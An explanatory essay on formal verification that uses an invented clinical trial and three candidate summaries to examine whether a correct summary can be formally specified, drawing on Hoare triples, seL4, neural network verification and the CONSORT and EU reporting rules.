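# Formally specifying open-ended generative tasks: the case of summarising clinical trial data

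## What a proof of correctness needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as it should. Engineers have used it on compilers, operating systems and cryptographic software. Every proof starts from a formal specification, a mathematical definition of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The specification for a program that sorts a list fits on two lines, but nobody has written a complete one for open-ended language tasks.

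Summarising a clinical trial is an open-ended generative task. A trial compares treatments in groups of patients, and its structured results (how many patients joined, what the researchers measured, which side effects appeared) form a trial record. A doctor, a journalist or a language model could write many different summaries of the same record, some good and some misleading. To prove that a system writes only correct summaries, one would first need a formal definition of a correct summary. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write that definition, and about what proof can achieve without it.

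### Sorting a list

A specification for a program usually comes in two halves. The precondition is a condition on the input, which whoever runs the program must meet. The postcondition is a condition on the result, which the program must then meet. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, joined the two in 1969 in what programmers now call a Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before program C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. Proving that C finishes requires a separate argument.

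Let C be a sorting program, x its input and y the list it outputs. P requires only that x be a finite list of whole numbers. A first attempt at Q might be that y is in order, meaning that for any two positions i < j, the number at position i is no larger than the number at position j.

Q is too weak because it never mentions x. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies Q, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The triple is true of both programs, so a proof checker would be right to accept a proof of it.

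The repair is a second condition, that y is a rearrangement of x: every number occurs in y exactly as many times as it occurs in x. (If x and y merely had to contain the same numbers, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.) The full specification is then

S(x, y): y is in order, and y is a rearrangement of x

and for each x exactly one y satisfies it. That uniqueness is a peculiarity of sorting numbers. If the program sorts patient files by age, two patients of the same age can go in either order and S accepts both results. A specification can accept any number of outputs, so the mere fact that a trial has many good summaries does not rule one out.

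A proof covers every input that meets P, including inputs that nobody tested. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues show how easily tests can miss a bug. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all pass is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%. They also cite an arithmetic overflow that remained in Java's standard binary search for nearly a decade because nobody's test inputs were large enough to trigger it. However, anyone who looked at the output of a single test would have caught the empty-list program, which a proof against the weak Q would never expose.

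### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification captures what people wanted. A sorting program that always returns an empty list passes verification against "the output is in order", but that specification fails validation because it doesn't require the output to contain the input's items.

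The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls which programs may touch which memory, shows how far the first job can be taken. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C implement an abstract specification. According to the seL4 project today, the C code in verified configurations does what the specification describes and nothing else. On some processors the proof extends to the compiled binary. Further theorems show that one application cannot alter another's data without authorisation. The proofs therefore rule out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows. The project reports no functional defects in the verified code since the team finished the proof of the C code in 2009. Defects did appear over the same period in unverified configurations and unverified boot code, which is about the closest the field comes to a controlled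 comparison.

But the theorem depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The team assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly, some 1,200 lines of boot code and the hardware all work correctly, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

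None of those premises concerns what users want from a kernel. According to the seL4 site, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The team therefore runs tests on code it has already proved correct, in effect testing whether the specification describes the interface the developers intended.

The problem with the empty list also occurs in much larger theorems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. They proved that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors in reply. A machine that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem. They acknowledge this and address it by running the system and watching the words appear.

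### From a program to a generative model

A language model differs from a sorting routine in that it may give a different answer each time. Write G for the model. Given an input x, it draws an output y from a probability distribution G(x) over texts. The natural counterpart of the Hoare triple is then:

for every x that satisfies P, the probability that S(x, y) holds, when y is drawn from G(x), is at least 1 − δ

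Here P specifies the admissible inputs, such as complete trial records in a standard format, and δ is the highest failure rate that people will tolerate. If δ = 0.001, the model may write a bad summary of each such record at most once in a thousand draws on average.

The words "for every x" make the statement above much stronger than a claim about average accuracy. Suppose one trial in a thousand stopped early, and G always summarises those trials incorrectly. G could still be right on 99.9% of trials, but it would not satisfy the statement, because its probability of producing a correct summary is zero for some records.

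One way to use such a statement is to prove it of the model once, before anyone relies on the model. The other is to leave the model unproved and check each output as it appears. Suppose a checker reads x and y and accepts only when S(x, y) holds. If the system releases only what the checker accepts, every released summary satisfies S, however bad G is. But the system may not release a summary for every record. If G produces an output satisfying S for a given record with probability p, the draws are independent and the checker accepts every such output, the system needs 1/p draws on average. If p = 0, it never releases a summary for that record.

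In *Prediction*, a blog post on AI and formal verification, Kleppmann (2025) relies on the second arrangement for machine-written proofs. He argues that it does little harm if a language model invents nonsense, because a small, trustworthy proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

Both routes need S. The first includes S in the theorem, and the second uses it as the standard for showing that the checker is sound. If S is only the weak sorting condition, either route will accept the empty list. Similarly, a checker that tested only whether every number in a summary also occurs in the trial record would accept a blank page.

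### Proofs about neural networks

Proving the statement for the model itself faces a second obstacle, which would remain even if S were perfect. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains its simplest form. A verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every admissible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are roughly 10^4,699 inputs that are 1,000 pieces long.

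So the prover has to analyse the inside of the network, which also takes a lot of computation. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, even proving that small changes to an input don't change the answer is NP-complete, which means no known method settles every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) add in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that graphics processor memory is the first limit reached in practice.

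An annual competition gives a fair picture of what the tools can attempt. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have been cut down to two and three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. The property to prove is that the label stays the same when each pixel shifts by at most 1/255.

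The language benchmark in the same competition is even smaller. It has two networks, each with a single hidden layer, that sort sentences into two classes. The networks receive each sentence as a point in a 30-dimensional space, and the tools must prove that every point in a given box falls in the right class. Whoever draws the box has to establish separately that it contains the sentences that mean the same thing.

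A different line of work tries to shorten the proof by first understanding the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The theorem they wanted has the form

the average of f(correct answer, model's answer) over the inputs is at least b

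where f is any score for which somebody has a formal specification. They used plain accuracy. (This is a statement about an average, so it is weaker than the "for every x" statement for G.) One can prove it by brute force: run the model on all 16.8 million inputs, at a cost of about 2^47 arithmetic operations, and read off the true accuracy, 99.92% on average across the models.

The alternative was to work out how the models do the task. They attend most to the larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A proof that used part of this understanding needed about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95%. Shorter proofs, at around 2^21 operations, guaranteed about 70% at best. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume that the parts of the network nobody could explain combine in the worst possible way. The error from this assumption compounds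 from one component to the next until the bound is useless.

That problem remains. In principle, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) removes the need to write each proof by hand by building it from a crosscoder, a tool that re-describes a network's activity at many layers using one shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this gave informative bounds for single layers but a vacuous one for the whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) aims to verify claims about small extracted circuits and does not attempt end-to-end verification of arbitrary language models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof-based methods of this kind still work only on small models.

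The two obstacles are independent. "Return the largest of four numbers" can be specified perfectly in one line, yet proving that even a toy network does it takes a lot of work. For trial summaries, one can avoid that work by checking outputs one at a time, but there is still no specification S to check them against.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proving code correct took more work than most software projects could justify. seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, which Kleppmann converts to half a person-day for each line of C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the verified C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Changing verified code was also laborious. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites one new feature in seL4 that required around a person-year of re-verification.

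By late 2026, AI agents were writing most such proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to go from an idea to a finished theorem about xv6, a kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and found 11 bugs in it along the way. Their proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines per line of kernel code, compared with 23 for seL4. Nobody has to read the proof because a proof checker checks it. Smaller jobs have become very cheap. On *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified code repositories, the best configuration spent $106 per completed repository, and the others spent between $182 and $464.

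The largest effort so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The specification took little effort because, as *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, a program generated all of it from models of the processor and the operating system, together with the property that the code never crashes. That works because "never crashes" means the same thing for every library. Proving that a library returns the right answer would need a separate specification.

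Kleppmann argues that once proofs are automatic, the difficulty will move to checking whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) writes, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. The verification company Galois instead argues in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that the pressing problem is that proofs made in different systems do not fit together.

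Mathematics offers some evidence for Kleppmann's side. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof language Lean, gives a two-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this error quickly. The post also reports that in about 38 of 290 mathematical papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the proofs had passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

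Kleppmann is optimistic about the shift because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he imagines AI agents helping to write specifications too. He is writing about software, where a programmer can usually say what the code should do. A doctor who asks for a correct summary of a trial knows roughly what she wants, but someone still has to turn that into conditions on x and y.

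## Writing the conditions for a summary of one clinical trial

Drug companies, regulators and doctors already use language models to summarise trial results. In the EU, a company that runs a drug trial must publish a lay summary, a plain-language account of the results for patients and the public, and some companies let a model write the first draft. Edwards (2025), writing for a working group from more than 15 organisations, recommends that medical writers and other experts then check and correct the draft. In 2023 a large batch of AI-written lay summaries was published online without proper human review, and later removed because of concerns about accuracy. According to Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, companies also use models to draft clinical reports.

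At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the readers are agency staff. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model tool that can summarise adverse events, the medical problems that patients have during a trial. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that several officials behind the agency's AI strategy have since left, but a page that the FDA (2026) published in November still describes such tools as part of its work. The company Atropos Health uses models to write short answers in English for doctors from the structured results of observational studies, which follow patients without assigning treatments at random. *RWESummary* (Mukerji, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes the task.

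### An invented trial

In this invented trial, researchers randomly assigned 200 patients to a new drug and 200 to a placebo (a dummy pill), then followed everyone for six months. Before starting, they named hospital admission for the disease as the primary outcome, the one the trial was designed to test.

| | Drug (200 patients) | Placebo (200 patients) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised (primary outcome) | 30 | 40 | risk ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.49 to 1.15 |
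| Had a serious adverse event | 24 | 12 | |
| Symptom score (secondary outcome) | improved more | improved less | p = 0.03 |

The risk ratio is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. The 95% interval is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, here from about half the placebo risk to 15% above it, so it is unclear from this trial whether the drug keeps people out of hospital. The p-value means that if the drug had no effect on symptoms, about 3% of such trials would still show a difference at least this large by chance. Serious adverse events, which here exclude the hospital admissions already counted, were twice as common on the drug. Per 100 patients, the drug group had 5 fewer people in hospital and 6 more with a serious adverse event than the placebo group.

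A family doctor wants a summary of at most 80 words. Here are three candidates.

> A: In this randomised trial, 30 of 200 patients on the drug and 40 of 200 on placebo went into hospital within six months (risk ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.49 to 1.15). The trial does not settle whether the drug prevents hospitalisation. Serious adverse events affected 24 patients on the drug and 12 on placebo. Symptom scores, a secondary outcome, improved more on the drug (p = 0.03).

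> B: Symptoms improved significantly more in patients on the drug than in patients on placebo (p = 0.03). 25% fewer patients went into hospital on the drug than on placebo.

> C: The trial randomised 400 patients, 200 to the drug and 200 to placebo, and analysed all of them. On the drug, 30 patients (15%) went into hospital and 170 (85%) did not. On placebo, 40 (20%) went into hospital and 160 (80%) did not. The risk ratio was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.15. On the drug, 24 patients (12%) had a serious adverse event and 176 (88%) did not. On placebo, 12 (6%) had one and 188 (94%) did not. The symptom score improved more on the drug than on placebo, with a p-value of 0.03.

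Both sentences in B are true, since 30 is 25% fewer than 40 and the groups are the same size. Most doctors would still call B a bad summary. The task is to write an S that rejects it.

The input x has to contain more than the trial record. Let x = (t, r, n), where t is the record, r the intended reader and n the word limit. A natural first attempt at S joins five conditions:

S(x, y): Numbers(t, y) and Entailed(t, y) and Covers(t, r, y) and NotMisled(t, r, y) and Suits(r, n, y)

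A human reader would probably reach these verdicts:

| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers: the numbers match the record | pass | pass | pass |
| Entailed: every sentence must be true if the record is | pass, given a rule of statistics | pass | pass |
| Covers: everything important is there | pass | fail | pass |
| NotMisled: the reader comes away with no false impression | pass | fail | probably pass |
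| Suits: the text fits the reader and the word limit | pass | pass | fail |

Because "and" joins the conditions, a summary fails if it breaks any one of them. A rounding error makes it fail, and so does reporting a benefit as a harm. Mukerji and colleagues use weighted scores instead, and give the most weight to the direction of an effect because they consider a reversed direction worse than a wrong number or a missing outcome.

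### Matching the numbers

The crudest version of Numbers requires every number in the summary to occur in the record. That would accept "24 patients on the drug went into hospital", because 24 occurs in the record, but for a different outcome. It would also reject "25% fewer", which is correct but doesn't occur in the record.

A better version breaks each numerical claim into a group g, an outcome o, a statistic k and a value v. "30 of 200 patients on the drug went into hospital" becomes (drug, hospitalised, count, 30). The condition is then

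for every (g, o, k, v) in Claims(y): value(t, g, o, k) = v, after rounding

where the function "value" looks the figure up or calculates it from others. A programmer can write "value" today, along with a rule for rounding. The undefined term is Claims, the step from English to the four parts. It has to recognise that "one in five", "20%" and "40 of 200" are the same claim, and that "5% fewer" could mean either five percentage points or a twentieth.

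Mukerji and colleagues wanted to check whether summaries gave the right numbers, the right direction of effect and all the meaningful outcomes. They judged that each check required some understanding of meaning, so they used a jury of language models for all three instead of writing formulas. The jury did worse when it made all the checks in one pass, which modestly supports keeping the conditions separate. The researchers add that people still need to check the jury's verdicts.

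### Entailment

Entailed has a compact form too:

for every sentence s in y: t ⊨ s

The notation t ⊨ s means that s is true in every situation in which t is true. If s is in a formal language, logic defines this relation exactly, and a program can check whether it holds for facts as simple as those in the table. If s is an English sentence, someone has to translate it into a formal language first.

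The condition would be useful. *Summaries of Clinical Trial Results for Laypersons* (2018), EU guidance from the expert group on clinical trials, includes a model text in which half the people in Group A and a quarter in Group B had less knee pain. It then says that fewer patients in Group A had knee pain. That does not follow, because someone whose pain has eased may still be in pain. Once somebody has translated both sentences into logic, a program can quickly find a counterexample.

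The guidance also has a model sentence for differences that are not statistically significant, which gives chance as the likely cause. That would be wrong for the invented trial, since an interval from 0.49 to 1.15 does not make chance the more likely explanation. For a similar case, Megnin, Collyar and colleagues (2021), in *Presenting secondary endpoints in plain language clinical trial result summaries*, suggest the safer wording that researchers cannot be certain whether chance or the treatment caused the difference.

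But a strict reading of entailment would also exclude the most useful sentence in A, that the trial "does not settle whether the drug prevents hospitalisation". That sentence follows from the table only with the help of a statistical rule, for example that a trial leaves the question open when the interval for the risk ratio includes 1. So the condition should be that t and K together entail s, where K is background knowledge. A statistician could easily write down this rule, but nobody has a complete K, because it would have to include the conventions of statistics, a good deal of medicine and the meanings of ordinary words. Errors in K would also let false conclusions pass, for example if K included the rule that p < 0.05 proves a drug works.

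B passes because both its sentences describe what happened to these 400 people. "The drug cuts hospital admissions by a quarter" would fail because it makes a claim about patients in general that the data don't establish. Many readers would take B to be making that general claim, because the wording in English is so similar.

A blank page also satisfies both Numbers and Entailed, just as the empty list satisfied the weak specification for sorting.

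### What is important

Covers is meant to rule out the blank page:

for every fact f in t: if Important(f, r), then y conveys f

This condition leaves "important" undefined. S needs a rule for finding the important facts because it has to work for every admissible record, including those of trials that nobody has run yet. For the invented trial alone, a list would be enough: the result for hospitalisation with its interval, and the serious adverse events in each group. With that list, A and C would pass and B would fail.

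Simple rules for choosing what to report soon fail. "Report every result with p below 0.05" would include the symptom score but omit hospitalisation, the outcome the trial was designed to test. "Report the primary outcome and every adverse event" works here, but a real record can list hundreds of kinds of adverse event, too many for a summary. Researchers have proposed much more sophisticated formulas for importance, but none has become the accepted definition for trial summaries.

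Even with a list of outcomes, it may be unclear what counts as covering one. Mukerji and colleagues print a model-written summary of a study that compared two classes of diabetes drug in people with lung disease. The summary names all seven outcomes, gives a p-value for each and reports no significant differences, but it gives no effect sizes. For flare-ups of bronchiectasis, a chronic lung condition, the structured results had an odds ratio of 0.40 with an interval from 0.155 to 1.03. The estimated odds of a hospital visit were therefore 60% lower with one class of drug, though the interval just includes no difference. The summary is complete if the important facts are the outcomes, but not if they are the effect sizes.

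Whether the symptom score belongs in a summary depends on another undefined phrase. The European Commission wants lay summaries to include "patient-relevant secondary endpoints" (an endpoint is an outcome that the trial measures), but Megnin and colleagues point out that neither the Commission nor its expert group defines them. Megnin and colleagues' own working definition requires that the trial's protocol named the endpoint as secondary in advance, that the protocol or the statistical plan described its analysis, and that the endpoint matters particularly to patients. A program could check the first two conditions against the protocol and the plan. They accept that the third can't be strictly defined and suggest asking patients.

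They also advise companies to choose these endpoints before anyone has seen the results. No condition on t and y can express that advice, because two companies could publish the same summary, word for word, when one had planned to report symptoms and the other chose them because p was 0.03. To distinguish the two cases, x would have to include the date when the company chose its endpoints.

### What the reader comes to believe

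A doctor who reads B quickly may conclude that the drug relieves symptoms, cuts hospital admissions by a quarter and has no serious harms worth mentioning. B never states the last of these, and it states the second only about the patients in the trial. One could try to rule out such impressions by writing

for every question q in Q: Belief(r, y, q) is close to Supported(t, q)

Q might contain "Does the drug keep people out of hospital?" and "How often does it do serious harm?" Supported is the answer that the record justifies, and Belief is the answer that reader r would give after reading y. Statisticians could begin to specify Supported, but Belief is a fact about people that isn't in the record or the summary.

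Researchers can measure belief by testing a text on real readers, as Raynor and colleagues did with a lay summary of a hay fever trial. But each test covers only one text and one group of readers, and S requires an answer for every text that a model might produce.

What one can write in logic is a set of rules about the text. For example:

- if y gives a relative figure such as "25% fewer", it also gives the number of patients in each group
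- y reports the primary outcome before any secondary outcome
- if y reports a benefit, it also reports the serious adverse events

The first rule is close to the expert group's advice to prefer absolute numbers to relative risks. The second is a crude form of Megnin and colleagues' recommendation to keep secondary results clearly apart from the primary result and not to overstate them. B breaks all three rules. They take little effort to apply and are probably worth enforcing, but each was easy to write only because B's faults were already known. Studies of spin describe many other ways to make a result look better than it is.

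B shows why this matters for S. It passes Numbers and Entailed, the conditions that a program could most nearly check. It fails only the conditions on importance and the reader's impression, the two whose central terms nobody has defined.

### Length and reading level

The first part of the last condition is that y has at most n words, which is the only part of S that is already completely formal. A has about 67 words, B about 31 and C about 100, so C fails. C would pass with a limit of 250 words, but a doctor would still see no reason for it to state that 170 patients did not go into hospital.

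Whether a text suits its reader is harder to define, and the usual substitute is a readability formula. The expert group lists several. One, for Italian, is the Gulpease index:

89 + (300 × number of sentences − 10 × number of letters) / number of words

The index is precise, but it depends only on three counts, so shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change the score. Flesch Reading Ease, a common formula for English, has the same weakness because it depends on the lengths of words and sentences. C even scores better than A on sentence length alone, with an average of about 14 words against 17. The expert group encourages writers to use these scores but warns that a text made of simple sentences may still explain little or nothing.

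### One record, several readers

Many different summaries of the invented trial should pass. A writer could move the harms in A to the front, or write "one in five" for 40 of 200, without making it worse. Three fair wordings for each of A's four sentences would give 81 acceptable texts, even with the order fixed. S can accept them all, as with the patient files sorted by age. The set of acceptable texts also depends on r, which is a harder problem.

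Suppose the reader is a member of the public. A now fails, because "risk ratio" and "95% interval" are technical terms that it leaves unexplained. A better summary would be:

> Fewer people went into hospital on the drug (30 of 200, or 15%) than on a dummy pill (40 of 200, or 20%). The trial was too small to tell whether the drug or chance caused this difference. More people had serious medical problems on the drug (24 of 200, or 12%) than on the dummy pill (12 of 200, or 6%). Symptoms eased more on the drug, but they were not the trial's main question.

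A doctor deciding what to prescribe would want to know how uncertain the result is, but this version gives no interval. Although both texts contain only true statements drawn from the same record, each suits only one of the two readers.

Some texts could serve both. From the counts one can calculate that the drug group had 5 fewer hospitalised patients per 100, with a 95% interval from 12 fewer to 2 more. "The drug might prevent as many as 12 hospital stays per 100 patients, or cause 2 more" gives a doctor the precision and most laypeople something they can follow. (The sentence also shows how much calculation the function "value" may have to support.)

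An FDA safety reviewer wants to know what happened to the 24 patients who had serious adverse events on the drug. The table doesn't include this, so no summary of the table can be adequate for the reviewer. In terms of the Hoare triple, the record fails the precondition P for that reader.

### The checklists that medicine already has

Medicine has no formal specification for a trial summary, but two lists cover part of what one would need. CONSORT is a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials that many journals endorse, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives 14 items for the abstract of a journal article. Annex V of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) sets out ten elements that every lay summary must contain, and Article 37 adds that laypeople must be able to understand the summary.

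Parts of both lists would be easy to automate:

| Required content | List | A program could check | People must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration or identification number | both | an exact match with the register | nothing |
| Numbers randomised and analysed in each group | CONSORT | a match with the record | nothing, once the text is in a fixed format |
| Primary outcome: result for each group, effect size and precision | CONSORT | the ratio and the interval, by recalculating them | whether the wording describes the outcome that the researchers registered |
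| Number of subjects, with age and gender breakdown | EU | a match with the record | how to explain who could join |
| Important harms in each group | CONSORT | the counts | which harms are important |
| Adverse reactions and their frequency | EU | the frequencies | whether the drug caused them |
| General interpretation, or comments on the outcome | both | that the passage exists | almost everything in it |
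| Understandable to laypeople | EU | word and sentence length | whether laypeople understand it |

The two lists are mostly attempts to specify the Covers condition in S. They replace "everything important" with named kinds of fact, which makes much of the condition checkable. The requirement that an abstract should not distort the results appears in the explanation accompanying the CONSORT items, not in the items themselves.

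Counting items would be a poor way to choose between summaries. A leaves out the funding, the registration number, the blinding (who knew which patients got the drug) and who was eligible, so it supplies only about half of the 14 items. Expanding B to 250 words by adding all of these would bring it to 12 items, still without the interval or the harms. A stricter rule, that every item must be present, would reject the expanded B, but it would also reject A, which served the doctor well in 67 words. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008), in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, found that 250 to 300 words were enough to cover their version of the list, so the strict rule suits journal abstracts but few shorter summaries.

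The lists also differ in what they recommend. CONSORT calls for an effect size and its precision, while the EU's expert group tells writers to avoid or explain terms such as "odds ratio" and "confidence interval". Neither is mistaken, because they are meant for summaries with different readers.

To decide what is important, the CONSORT group consulted people with an interest in trial reporting. For the 2008 list, it invited 109 of them to rate 27 candidate items over three rounds, and 26 participants then discussed the results at a meeting. They decided which kinds of fact matter, such as funding or harms, and a program can apply much of that decision without further human judgement. The decision has had to be made again as opinion changed, and more than 300 people took part in the survey for the 2025 revision of CONSORT as a whole.

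This method can't fully specify how a summary should report harms. The experts had good reason to agree that an abstract should include them. The 2008 paper cites a review of 107 trials that had data on adverse events, of which only 66 mentioned harms in the title or abstract. But the item reads "important harms", and neither version defines "important". Hopewell and colleagues also ask authors to balance benefits and harms in their conclusions. In the invented trial, that means weighing 5 fewer people in hospital per 100 against 6 more with a serious adverse event. Two doctors could agree on every number in the record and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

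## The view that no complete specification can be written

Some researchers think that the undefined terms in S will never go away, because most useful tasks have no complete formal specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, where people write specifications for a living, defends this view with a thought experiment. Aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless someone formally verifies GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. The job would be extremely expensive, but computer scientists know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could provide one, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

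Galois concludes that verifying a system that has a good formal specification is possible but expensive. But the company sees reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification outside a few domains.

### Five marks of a good specification

The essay lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications tend to share. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read structured data) have them naturally, and these are also the success stories of formal verification. Trial summaries do less well:

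| Mark | What it means | A specification for trial summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | simple mathematical notions are enough to write it | the five conditions fit on one line, but "important" and "belief" are not mathematical notions |
| Easy to reason about | people can study the specification instead of the system | possible for the numbers, but for most of the rest someone has to read each summary |
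| Encapsulated | it describes what happens at a clear boundary between inside and outside | a record goes in and a text comes out, but the reader's impression is in neither |
| Broadly agreed upon | designers and users accept that the system should match it | CONSORT and the EU's expert group give different advice on effect sizes |
| Stable under change | it changes little when the system evolves | fairly good: CONSORT's 2008 list for abstracts lasted until 2025 |

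The five marks are a rule of thumb, so lacking some of them doesn't prove that a task is impossible to specify. Trial summaries are also better candidates for specification than web browsers, whose features change constantly. Of the five marks, trial summaries probably fall furthest short on agreement.

Galois adds that most systems have too many partial specifications, none of which match. One client offers a two-slide presentation and another a 7,000-page requirements document. When the company's engineers ask whether the specification should allow some behaviour, clients often reply that they have never thought about it. A doctor might well give the same answer if asked whether a summary must mention a harm that affected two patients on the drug and none on placebo.

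### The attempt to formalise PDF

The essay's main example is the PDF document format. It ought to be an easy case, since PDF has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of example files and many programs that read them. Galois spent several years formalising it in SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the purpose.

Most PDF files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Users blame the reading program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair files that break the standard, and each repairs them slightly differently. Two programs can therefore interpret the same faulty file in two ways, and nothing settles which interpretation is right.

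By the end of the project, the team had a formal specification that described neither how real PDF readers behave nor how the team thought they should behave. Galois is proud of the work but does not know how to get from that specification to one that people would accept.

A trial record settles more questions than the PDF standard does. No reader disputes that 30 of 200 patients on the drug were hospitalised, so a summary that gives the number as 50 is wrong for everyone. The PDF case applies better to the conditions on importance and the reader's impression, where several reasonable practices exist and no authority chooses between them.

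### Ambiguous requests

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) consider the same problem from the point of view of someone prompting a language model. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which lets the user check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, because the user can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear request, but it gives the user no way to tell that "Mississippi" is the wrong answer.

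Stoica and colleagues call a request inherently ambiguous if it is very hard or infeasible to make it precise. Their example is a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style, since the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one. By contrast, "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" becomes precise once the user says which Venice, which Paris and what means of transport. They think the ambiguity in many requests can be resolved in this way, so they are more hopeful than Galois.

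"Summarise this trial" is somewhere between the poem and the journey. Adding the reader and the word limit to the input, as x = (t, r, n) does, removes much of the ambiguity but doesn't specify which harms are important. Checking the summary is also hard for the person who most needs it, because a doctor who sees only B cannot tell that the serious adverse events are missing.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

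"The specification doesn't exist" can mean at least three things:

- **Nobody has written it.** This is true of trial summaries today, but someone could change it tomorrow.
- **There is no settled fact for it to capture.** Suppose two competent doctors knew everything relevant and still disagreed about whether a summary was acceptable. Any S would then have to side with one of them.
- **Someone could write it, but nobody could confirm that it was right.** Even a perfect S would need validation. People can compare its verdicts with their own on a thousand summaries, but S also covers all the summaries they haven't compared.

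Only the absence of a settled fact would make a complete specification strictly impossible, and even then it would rule out only a specification meant for everybody. Each doctor might still have a consistent standard of her own, or a journal could impose one. Being unable to confirm S is a weaker obstacle, and it also applies to seL4.

*Specifications Don't Exist* uses more than one of these meanings. Its web browser example shows that nobody has written a specification, while its PDF example shows that for many inputs there is no settled behaviour to specify. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 forum post on AI safety, says that people might one day describe safe behaviour in mathematics or philosophy without finding a version that a computer can use. The post suggests that the difference may come down to tools.

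### The early debate about program verification

The worry is much older than language models. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the project of proving programs correct. Most of their paper is about proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing, simplifying and using it, whereas nobody would willingly read the proof of a program. They also thought it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work.

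Events have refuted that part of the argument: a program checked the proofs about seL4 and xv6, so nobody had to read them.

Their remarks on specifications have lasted better. They argued that because the requirement for a program starts out informal and the program is formal, somebody has to take an informal step between them. They found this self-evident and were surprised that it was controversial. They added that the specifications of algorithms are tidy and can stay the same for centuries, while those of real systems are immense and change daily. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) revives part of this complaint against people who want AI agents to generate programs from specification documents. It disputes that such documents are simpler than the code.

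In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) supporting the paper, a software developer could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. However, the developer distinguished bugs in a program from errors in its specification.

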